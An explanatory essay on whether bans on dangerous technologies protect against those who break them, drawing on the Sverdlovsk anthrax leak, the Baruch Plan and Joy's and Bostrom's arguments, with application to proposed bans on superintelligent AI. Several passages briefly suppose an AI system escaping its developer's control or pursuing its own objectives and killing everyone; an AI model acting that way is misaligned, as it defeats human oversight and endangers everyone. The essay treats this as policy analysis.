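# Whether a ban on a dangerous technology protects against those who break it, and whether the technology's developers can enforce it

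## What a ban covers and whom it protects

A ban on a technology is a rule against developing or possessing it. States have agreed on bans for biological weapons, chemical weapons and lasers that permanently blind, and some politicians and researchers now want one for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). A country that keeps to a ban gives up its own programme and so will not cause a disaster through it, but other countries may still have theirs.

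In April 1979 a plume of anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax plant (Wampler and Blanton 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries had signed the 1972 treaty banning them. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. A 1994 study, whose abstract is in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

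Closing the American programme ruled out such an accident at an American weapons plant, but it could not ensure that a Soviet plant replaced its filters. The human deaths were all in and around Sverdlovsk because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. If the plant had been growing a contagious germ, the outbreak could have reached countries that had given up such weapons, including the United States.

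### Three kinds of ban

Bans differ in whom they bind. A renunciation is a ban that one party adopts for itself, without waiting for others. The American decision of 1969 was one. Germany made a smaller one in the First World War, when it withdrew its saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, includes the bayonet among its historical cases of restraint. A renunciation leaves everyone else as free as before. The US Defense Department's promise to keep broad command and control over autonomous weapons is a milder form of self-restraint, and the political scientist Trager observes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that it does nothing to stop those weapons spreading.

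A national law reaches further, because it binds every person and company under a state's jurisdiction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar put before the US Congress, would be such a law. A national law doesn't bind laboratories abroad, though the state that passed it can still put pressure on other governments or refuse to sell them equipment.

An international agreement binds the states that join it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the small office that serves its members. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points out that member states are responsible for giving the treaty legal force. It therefore applies to a company or a university only through its country's own laws and inspectors. If a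 state signs and then does nothing, its laboratories are about as restricted as they were before.

The convention prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that it does not prohibit research on defences against them. Such research can involve keeping live anthrax to test a vaccine, so a country in full compliance with the convention could have an anthrax accident. This possibility came up in the argument over Sverdlovsk. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who led the 1994 study, estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, little enough that a defensive laboratory might have lost it. American intelligence analysts thought the amount must have run to pounds, and Wampler and Blanton cite a senior Soviet defector who described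 industrial production at the site. The defector's account and Yeltsin's admission make a weapons plant the much more likely source.

### Attack, misuse and accident

Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of a technology. When a rival state does it, it is usually called an attack. Misuse can also come from a third party, such as a terrorist group or a lone criminal, who may have built, bought or stolen the weapon. The anthrax letters sent to media and congressional offices in the United States in 2001 are an example. An accident is harm that nobody intended. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident, and an AI system escaping its developer's control would be one too.

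A ban reduces some of these dangers more than others. A country that renounces a weapon and complies fully removes the chance of an accident in its own plants and leaves thieves and disloyal employees one fewer stock to steal from. Its compliance does not remove the danger of attack by a rival, and may even increase it. CNAS argues that fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, but international disapproval does not. A state that has destroyed its own stocks can no longer retaliate in kind, though it may have other weapons that deter an enemy just as well.

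Threats of reprisal do little to prevent accidents. No one in Sverdlovsk decided to release anthrax, so there was no one to dissuade at the moment of release. A foreign government that wanted to prevent the leak would have had to get the plant closed or run more carefully beforehand. Terrorists do choose to do harm, but they don't sign treaties, and a treaty affects them only if the states where they live, buy supplies and recruit enforce it.

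### Arms control, nonproliferation, verification and enforcement

Arms control means agreements by which states limit the development, production or use of weapons. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for instance, the naval powers accepted limits on their warships, largely to avoid an expensive arms race. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the underlying view in 1961, in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", since neither side wants an accidental war or ruinous expense. Arms control therefore requires at least two parties, and the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron". A state that renounces a weapon on its own is not practising arms control, although it may hope that its rivals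 will do the same.

Nonproliferation means keeping a technology from those who do not yet have it. The standard example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Unlike a ban on everyone, nonproliferation lets some states keep the weapon, and those states have their own motive for preventing others from getting it.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement. A treaty can provide for inspections, or a state can rely on its own spies and satellites. After rumours of an accident at Sverdlovsk reached the West, American analysts went back to intelligence from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. This evidence was suggestive but fell well short of proof. As late as 1989, Meselson, who had no stake in protecting Moscow, told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured the tainted-meat explanation. He came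 to accept the American view after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, seeing the autopsy slides and plotting the victims on a map.

Enforcement is whatever others do to stop or punish a party that breaks a ban or refuses to join it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating may complain to the United Nations Security Council, which can investigate. According to the Arms Control Association, the council has never done so. Any of its five permanent members, which in 1979 included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

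### Who the developer is

The developer of a technology is whoever can build it, whether a state or a company. Nuclear and biological weapons have nearly always been developed by states, but AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes in warning against comparing AI too closely with nuclear weapons.

A government can fine a company, search its offices or shut it down, but only other states can act against a state that breaks a ban. A company that owns a powerful technology also lacks the ordinary tools of enforcement, such as imposing sanctions or sending inspectors into a foreign country. In the nuclear case, the government that built the weapon also had an army and might force others to give the weapon up. With AI, the developer and the enforcer are separate, unless the government takes the technology over or the technology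 itself turns out to be a means of compulsion.

### Two claims

The argument over bans comes down to two claims, and either can be true without the other.

1. A ban protects the party that adopts it from others only as far as those others comply.
2. For some weapons, the developer can make others comply.

CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof as saying that a ban could hardly be called successful if most of the world had ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon had not. Sverdlovsk shows that a state can ratify a ban and still break it. But the claim that a ban protects only as far as states comply with it is complicated by the fact that compliance comes in degrees, and a ban may change the conduct even of those who cheat. Trager thinks the convention on biological weapons probably did a good deal to reduce their influence on world affairs despite the huge Soviet violation,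 because almost no state will now claim to have such weapons and no scientist can admit to working on them. Trager concedes, however, that nobody can know with much confidence what states would have built without the treaty. One party's restraint might also make others less eager to build, in which case renouncing the technology would bring about some compliance without any agreement.

The claim that a developer can compel others is more contentious, and it matters more. If it is true of some weapon, a country that renounces that weapon also gives up a way of restraining everyone else, and might end up in greater danger than before. If the claim is false, the country does not lose any ability to restrain others by abstaining, since owning the weapon would not have stopped the accident abroad.

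Trager comes close to defending an arrangement in which only a few states may develop autonomous weapons. Trager argues that some powerful states will not forgo these weapons, and will not accept inspections intrusive enough to prove that they had. It may then be better to let a few states develop and even stockpile them, because those states would want to preserve their privilege and would police everyone else. States that abstained would receive security guarantees in return. Trager models this arrangement on the nuclear regime. Having a reason to police other states doesn't guarantee the ability to do so, which probably varies a good deal from one weapon to another.

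Advocates of an AI ban doubt that the nuclear model applies to AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, a speaker argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas an AI that is far more capable than people and has the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its owner. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments may be reckless enough to go ahead anyway and concludes that a ban would need monitoring and strict enforcement. An owner could not use such an AI to police others, so enforcement would have to rely on other means.

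### Three test cases

Nuclear weapons are the case where the first developer had the best chance of stopping others, because only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949. At the start of 2026, nine states had them. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the total at about 12,187 warheads, 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. The United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent of all warheads.

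The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons internationally since it entered into force in 1975. The convention's support unit counts 189 member states, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 after two accessions in 2025. The convention still has no formal verification system. Governments began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen it in the 1990s but abandoned the attempt in 2001, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A working group has taken up the question again and is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

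No international ban covers advanced AI. Most proposals for one target superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, from scientific research to planning a campaign. The leading AI companies are openly trying to build it, as an article in Persuasion stresses. The article adds that a superintelligent system could pursue objectives of its own, unlike every earlier weapon, such as a warhead, which does nothing until somebody decides to use it. The capability threshold depends on how a ban is drafted, and Sanders and Casar would set it lower, at systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

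Many proposals also set limits on training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. During training, computers process vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The largest models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which require thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity that outsiders might be able to find. However, two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in what they can do.

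## The power to build and the power to prevent

Preventive power is how much having a technology helps its owner reduce the chance that others will cause a catastrophe with it. A state can have great power to build and destroy but very little power to prevent. In 1979 the United States could have destroyed Sverdlovsk within an hour, but it had no way to make the Soviet bioweapons plant there replace the missing filter that let anthrax escape.

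Some states can restrain others without owning the dangerous technology. A country that is the only maker of a machine needed to build the technology can refuse to sell that machine, even after renouncing the technology itself. The preventive power that matters in judging a ban is therefore the power a country would lose by giving the technology up.

### Five ways to restrain others

An owner of the technology might restrain others by threatening retaliation, defending against its effects, destroying a rival's programme, bargaining, imposing sanctions, or helping others to be safe.

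Threatening retaliation is the classic form of deterrence, which the Center on Law and Security (2015) defines as preventing an unwanted act by influencing how an adversary weighs gains and losses. The threat requires a weapon that the adversary fears, but this seldom has to be the same kind of weapon the adversary would use. A country without germ weapons can threaten to answer a germ attack with bombs. Deterring a nuclear attack without nuclear weapons is harder, since a nuclear-armed state may not much fear an enemy that has only tanks.

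Defence against a dangerous technology's effects includes vaccines, missile interceptors and repairs to faulty software. This defence requires knowledge of the technology and perhaps samples of it. A vaccine laboratory needs some of the germ, but not tonnes of it or a bomb to spread it, so a country can renounce the weapon and keep working on the vaccine.

Destroying a rival's programme takes bombers, saboteurs or hackers. States have attacked nuclear sites this way, and some strategists want to threaten AI projects with sabotage. Police do the same thing on a small scale when they raid a terrorist's laboratory. None of these attackers needs to have the technology themselves, unless it is the best tool for the attack or protects them from reprisals. Bombing is riskier when the target holds germs, because a strike on a full anthrax plant could release the spores.

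Bargaining and sanctions depend mostly on money, markets and allies. A state that owns the technology can also offer to dismantle its programme if its rival does the same. A country that renounces a weapon unconditionally can no longer make that offer, and gains goodwill at most.

Helping others to be safe means sharing alarms, locks, plant designs and training, as nuclear states have sometimes done. The people who have run a dangerous plant usually know best how one fails. They keep this knowledge after the plant closes, but it will go out of date if the technology changes. A rival that receives this help may also feel safer running a bigger programme.

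The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which targets a state's intention to do harm, from deterrence by denial, which targets its capabilities by depriving it of the means or making them ineffective. Retaliation is punishment, while defence and destruction are denial. An accident requires a capability but no intention, so one would expect denial to work against accidents and punishment to fail.

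The table gives rough judgements for typical cases.

| Way of restraining others | Needs the dangerous technology itself? | Attack by a state | Misuse by a terrorist or criminal | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening retaliation | Seldom; another feared weapon will usually do | Often works | Weak | Fails, though it may discourage a reckless programme |
| Defending against the effects | Knowledge and perhaps samples | Works if a defence exists | Works if a defence exists | Works if a defence exists |
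| Destroying the programme | No | Works if in time, but may start a war | Works if police find the culprits | Works if in time, but may cause a release |
| Bargaining or sanctions | No, though the owner can offer to give it up | Sometimes works | Only through states that police their citizens | Sometimes works, if plants close or improve |
| Helping others to be safe | Experience of it helps | Fails | Some help, by preventing theft | Works if the other side accepts it |

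The case for keeping a dangerous weapon is strongest when the aim is to threaten a state that has the same weapon. But a weapon kept for that purpose does the least to protect against accidents.

### Why retaliation does not deter an accident

A threat works by changing a decision. Suppose a government thinks it would gain something by launching a missile, but its enemy has promised to destroy its capital in return. The government holds back because it expects to lose more than it would gain. For the threat to work, somebody must be considering the launch, know of the threat and be able to refrain.

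The first of these conditions was missing at Sverdlovsk. No one there was deciding whether to release anthrax, so an American threat to bomb Moscow after any release would have had no such decision to influence. The staff already had an excellent reason to be careful, since the spores could kill them and their neighbours, and a foreign threat would probably have added little to that.

But somebody chose to build the plant, put it in a city and run it with lax maintenance, and a threat can deter those choices. Suppose a country's leaders think their plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, and other states credibly threaten to punish such a leak in a way that would cost the country $100 billion. The threat adds $1 billion a year to the expected cost of running the plant, which might be enough to make the leaders buy better filters or close it.

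This reply is correct, but it depends on the leaders' own estimate of the risk, and people who underestimate a risk will also underestimate any penalty attached to it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo. The scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Those scientists could have taken a threat of punishment for exceeding 8 megatons seriously and still gone ahead.

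Threats can also make matters worse. A state that expects punishment for an accident has a reason to hide it, and the Soviet government hid the Sverdlovsk leak for thirteen years even without a threat of bombing. Fear of a rival may also drive a programme to take risks. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. Its leaders would have liked to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler might not, and might have tested the bomb anyway. A further threat from Germany would have given them a reason to hurry.

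It makes more sense to threaten a state for running a dangerous plant than for having an accident, because the penalty then doesn't depend on bad luck. But this requires knowing what happens inside the plant, and outsiders could not agree on what had happened at Sverdlovsk even after people had died.

The same problems arise when a third party misuses a weapon. A terrorist group may have no territory to bomb, so some strategists would threaten the state that supplied its nuclear material. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) calls the prospects for such deterrence uncertain, since it relies on tracing the material after an anonymous attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Report Calls for New Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* adds that these threats can help nuclear security when used wisely but could deeply undermine it if used indiscriminately. For example, a government that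 expects to be blamed for missing uranium may not ask for help finding it.

### The offence-defence balance

A defence is attractive because it works whatever the cause of the danger. A vaccine protects against a germ whether it leaks from a laboratory or an enemy sprays it from an aircraft. How well a country can protect itself depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning the relative ease of attacking and defending.

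*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), uses the balance between attack and defence to explain when states that want only to be left alone will still arm against each other. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any country with colonies or a coast had reason to fear that navy. Jervis called this the security dilemma, and thought it was most severe when attack is easier than defence.

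Jervis measured the balance in two ways. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, it can answer the rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race tends to peter out. He also asked whether a state would do better to strike first with the forces it has or wait to be attacked. In 1914 most European leaders thought they should strike first, but with trenches and machine guns, waiting was the better choice.

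A state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours if they can tell its defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, cannot be used to invade another country. But a laboratory that grows anthrax to test vaccines looks much like one that grows it for bombs.

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly. Jervis accepted the general view that defence against them is impossible, but argued that the result was much the same as if defence had the advantage, because an attacker would face destruction in return and so would have no reason to attack. This holds only for deliberate attacks. Deterrence does not prevent a missile from being launched by mistake, and the country it is heading for still has no defence.

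Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance can also shift as both sides spend more. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express this balance as a ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. The ratio can change with spending because, for example, half a wall along a border gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, since the enemy can go round it. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940.

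Their model of attacks on software shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that a program has *N* hidden flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, and both search at random. On average the attacker then ends up with this many usable flaws:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. The figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Equal growth in spending therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

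Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

1. The defender can stop an attack at any point that it covers fully.
2. With enough money, the defender can cover every point.
3. With less money, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors packed densely enough to leave no gaps would get in one another's way. If each missile faces one interceptor with an even chance of hitting it, about five missiles get through when ten are fired, and about fifty when a hundred are. More missiles therefore hit the target when both sides spend more.

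Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Their conditions suggest that much would depend on whether a country could protect nearly everyone before the pathogen arrived. It might manage this against a familiar pathogen, but probably not against a new one. An accident is easier to defend against than an attack in one respect, because nobody aims it at the gaps in a defense. This helps somewhat with anthrax, which drifts with the wind, but very little with a contagious disease, which will spread to unprotected people without being aimed at them.

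Scholars dispute how much the balance explains. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance affects the likelihood of war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the usual view that states do worse the easier attack becomes. In its model, they do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. Whichever view is right, a country considering a ban still needs to know whether it can afford a defence against what others may do.

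### A doomsday device, a perfect shield and easy nuclear weapons

A country might build a doomsday device, a machine that will kill everyone on earth if anyone attacks the country. The device might deter attack very well. If a rival then started building one, the first country could threaten to set off its own device unless the rival stopped. But carrying out the threat would be suicide, so the rival probably wouldn't believe it. If the rival finished its device and a failed circuit set it off, the first country's people would die along with everyone else.

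The owner's device also adds a danger. Suppose two countries each have a device with an independent 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake in any year. The chance of disaster is then 1.99 per cent a year. If one country dismantles its device, it nearly halves that chance, to 1 per cent, but it has no control over the remaining risk and loses whatever protection from attack its device gave it.

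Now imagine that a dangerous technology also provides a perfect shield, so that no attack, terrorist crime or accident abroad can hurt anyone inside. A country that renounced this technology would sacrifice a protection that did not depend on anyone else's good behaviour. But while the country kept the shield, people outside it would be no safer, and might well be in more danger. Jervis notes that a state made invulnerable by its superior power has a base from which to exploit others, and that its more vulnerable neighbours will then acquire more arms. More programmes outside the shield would mean more accidents there. The owner could extend the shield to everyone, which would be the fullest kind of preventive power, provided that the others trusted the owner not to switch it off.

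The third case is Bostrom's "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, but Bostrom supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In this scenario, Szilard and Einstein warn President Roosevelt, who manages to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs wonder why. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell their friends. Even if, improbably, nobody in the United States talks, scientists in other countries discover the secret for themselves.

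Having the bomb first would give the United States almost no power over these people. It could not bomb every kitchen where somebody might have glass and a battery, and it would have no defense against their bombs. It could threaten to kill anyone who used one, but Bostrom argues that some people would destroy a city even if it meant their own deaths. He calls them the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion.

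Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing would stop people who break a ban. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials step in when somebody starts acting suspiciously. He estimates that it would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. It would require cameras, computers and governments willing to use them, but no nuclear weapons. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that anyone who looks for unnoticed benefits of stronger government should also look for unnoticed dangers. A government able to watch everybody all the time would certainly be one such danger.

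### Joy's argument for giving technologies up

In 2000 the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that humanity should give up some technologies altogether. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These technologies can produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or crime could do almost unlimited damage.
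2. Individuals and small groups will be able to use them, because they require knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants.
3. No shield can protect people in time, or none that would be less dangerous than the technologies themselves.
4. Escape into space would leave most people behind.
5. Therefore people must give up the most dangerous of these technologies.

Joy supports the third premise with two examples. One is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Joy quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. If three per cent of a thousand warheads got through, thirty would land, enough to destroy a lot of cities. The other is the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's proposal for an artificial immune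 system to protect the natural world from tiny self-copying machines. Joy replies that this system might attack the natural world, much as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

Joy asserts without argument that shields against genetic engineering and robotics face similar difficulties. This conclusion is hasty, since vaccines protect people from some germs, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that defence can sometimes gain as spending rises. Joy also considers only one of the five ways of restraining others. Even if no shield is possible, a state might be able to destroy a dangerous laboratory or persuade its owners to close it.

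Even if all four premises are true, a particular country would not necessarily be safe, or even much safer, if it gave these technologies up. If it closed its nanotechnology laboratories while its neighbour kept some open, self-copying machines could still escape from the neighbour's laboratory and consume every living thing in both countries and beyond. The argument must also assume that other countries will give the technology up, or at least that the country has reason to think removing its own share of the risk is worth the sacrifice.

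The third premise widens this gap. Without a shield, a country is completely exposed to its neighbours' recklessness, so the stronger the argument that no shield is possible, the more a ban depends on everyone keeping to it.

Joy sees at least part of the difficulty. He writes of humanity agreeing "as a species" on what to give up, and he wants inspections, a code of ethics for scientists, and whistleblowers. The inspections would resemble those that governments were then still negotiating for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale.

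His main example of success, however, is the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. Joy explains that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so the United States would have created threats to itself by developing them. This is a good reason for one country to hold back even if others do not, since a secret that nobody has discovered cannot leak. But the reason holds only as long as others cannot make the discovery themselves, and the Soviet Union had many biologists who could have made it.

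Critics attacked Joy's relinquishment proposal at once, and *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called it unrealistic. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological progress would be a catastrophe in itself, but that it makes sense to forgo particular inventions, such as a method of enriching uranium with lasers that would make bombs cheaper. Delay can be useful even if somebody else will eventually build the technology, because it leaves more time to prepare defences. Bostrom is less hopeful about a single party acting cautiously. Its caution would do basically nothing if almost anyone could build the weapon. If the technology has a hidden flaw, caution by whoever is about to build it first might save everyone, but only if there is no "onrush of incautious actors" close behind.

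## Nuclear weapons: how far the first owners could stop others

If any weapon lets its first owner stop others from making it, nuclear weapons should. They are far harder to make than Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and metal, because their plutonium or enriched uranium comes from large, expensive plants. Outsiders can sometimes find and bomb these plants. The United States also had a monopoly for four years, during which nobody could respond to an American atomic attack with atomic weapons of their own.

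The United States still failed to prevent the first nuclear tests by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Four more states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built a few before dismantling them. But the United States never wanted to bomb Britain or France, and dozens of countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. It is harder to work out how much of their restraint came from American nuclear weapons and how much from American money, allies and conventional forces.

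### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials knew that the monopoly would not last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not keep the world's uranium to itself. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how American officials tried to put atomic energy under international control before then.

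A group of consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the most detailed plan in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough if every country ran its own plants, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries with only the harmless ones. Anyone who found a national enrichment plant would then know its owner was cheating, without having to guess what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that this scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

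President Truman gave the job of presenting an American proposal to Bernard Baruch, a financier who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. His version went roughly as follows:

1. International officials would begin by surveying Soviet uranium and other resources.
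2. The new authority would own or manage the activities that were dangerous to world security. It would license and inspect the rest, and private companies could do the mining and refining.
3. The punishment for a violation could include atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
4. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force.

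According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this order of events would have given the United States a hidden veto, because it would have learned the Soviet Union's secrets before giving up much itself and could then have walked away.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months, and the veto would stay. Each country's own laws would set the penalties, so the Soviet government would have decided how to punish a Soviet violation. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

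Baruch cared a great deal about removing the veto, but several of his critics thought this was wasted effort. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, without the Security Council's approval. The real threat behind the plan was the American bomber force, which would have become less threatening as the United States handed over its bombs. By the last stage, punishing a cheat would have depended on ordinary armies, because a sole owner that joins a ban on its own weapon gives up its special means of enforcing the ban.

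### Why the Soviet Union refused

Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of the plan for international control. After Hiroshima he committed the country fully to building a bomb, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

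Even a less suspicious leader would have had reasons to say no. Inspectors would have found the Soviet mines and plants, and American bombers could then have hit them. Wallace told Truman that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn warned that the international authority would probably be American in practice. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control.

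The American monopoly was therefore part of the reason the Soviet government refused. Only the United States could carry out the swift and sure punishment Baruch proposed, and it was the country the Soviet government feared most. Policing the ban also required the same information as attacking the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet government to threaten its existence.

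The bomb also didn't give American diplomats much leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line at first, but came to support international control in late 1945 after he realised that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. He could not believably threaten to use it, because nobody expected the United States to destroy Moscow over a quarrel about Romania.

American ownership also helped the bomb to spread. The attacks on Japan led the Soviet Union to speed up its project and Britain to restart its own. Six days after Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked, partly to justify the money spent. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave Moscow much more information. This fits Joy's reason for renouncing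 germ weapons, that a country which develops a weapon gives others something to copy. But Soviet physicists knew the basic science and would probably have built a bomb eventually without American help.

### Preventive war

If Stalin would not agree to a ban, the United States could have tried to impose one. A wide range of people wanted it to. Curtis LeMay and several other generals favoured using force while only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum: accept the Baruch Plan, or the United States would destroy its atomic plants with atomic bombs. The political scientist James Burnham wanted to try subversion first and air strikes if that failed.

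The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually on the side of peace, also called for the United States to threaten war. A member of the audience at one of his speeches remembered him going further and arguing, in effect, that:

1. The Soviet Union would soon have the bomb.
2. Once both superpowers had it, they would sooner or later fight a war.
3. That war would be far worse than either world war.
4. Only an American nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb could prevent it.

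The second premise of Russell's argument is its weak point. More than 75 years after the first Soviet test, the two countries have not fought that war, though there were some very close calls and they may have been lucky. A government following the argument would also have to accept a certain war now to avoid a probable one later, which would be reasonable only if the early war were much smaller.

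Zaidi and Dafoe think that even limited strikes on Soviet plants would probably have started a general war. The Soviet army would have invaded Europe and parts of Asia and stayed for at least a year, and millions of Soviet citizens would have died. Even when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union could discourage an American attack because it had a very large army close to places the Americans cared about. The American stockpile was also small, with fewer than twenty bombs in 1947.

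There were political reasons too. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Some officials thought that starting a war would betray the country's principles, and many believed that alliances and aid to Europe could contain the Soviet Union more cheaply.

American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, did not believe that Soviet industry could build a bomb soon or that the country had enough good uranium. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Some officials were so confident that they opposed funding a system to detect Soviet tests. Because American leaders had little information about the Soviet programme, they did not know how soon they would have to attack to stop it, and they had no reliable list of targets. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most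 of them.

The United States could perhaps have stopped the Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful preventive strike among the unlikely events that might have led to international control, and a more ruthless government might have tried one and succeeded. But the power to prevent a danger is of little use if using it does more harm than the danger itself, and in the late 1940s the harm would probably have included the loss of Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome, since this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it.

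### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is one of the reasons usually given for the lower number.

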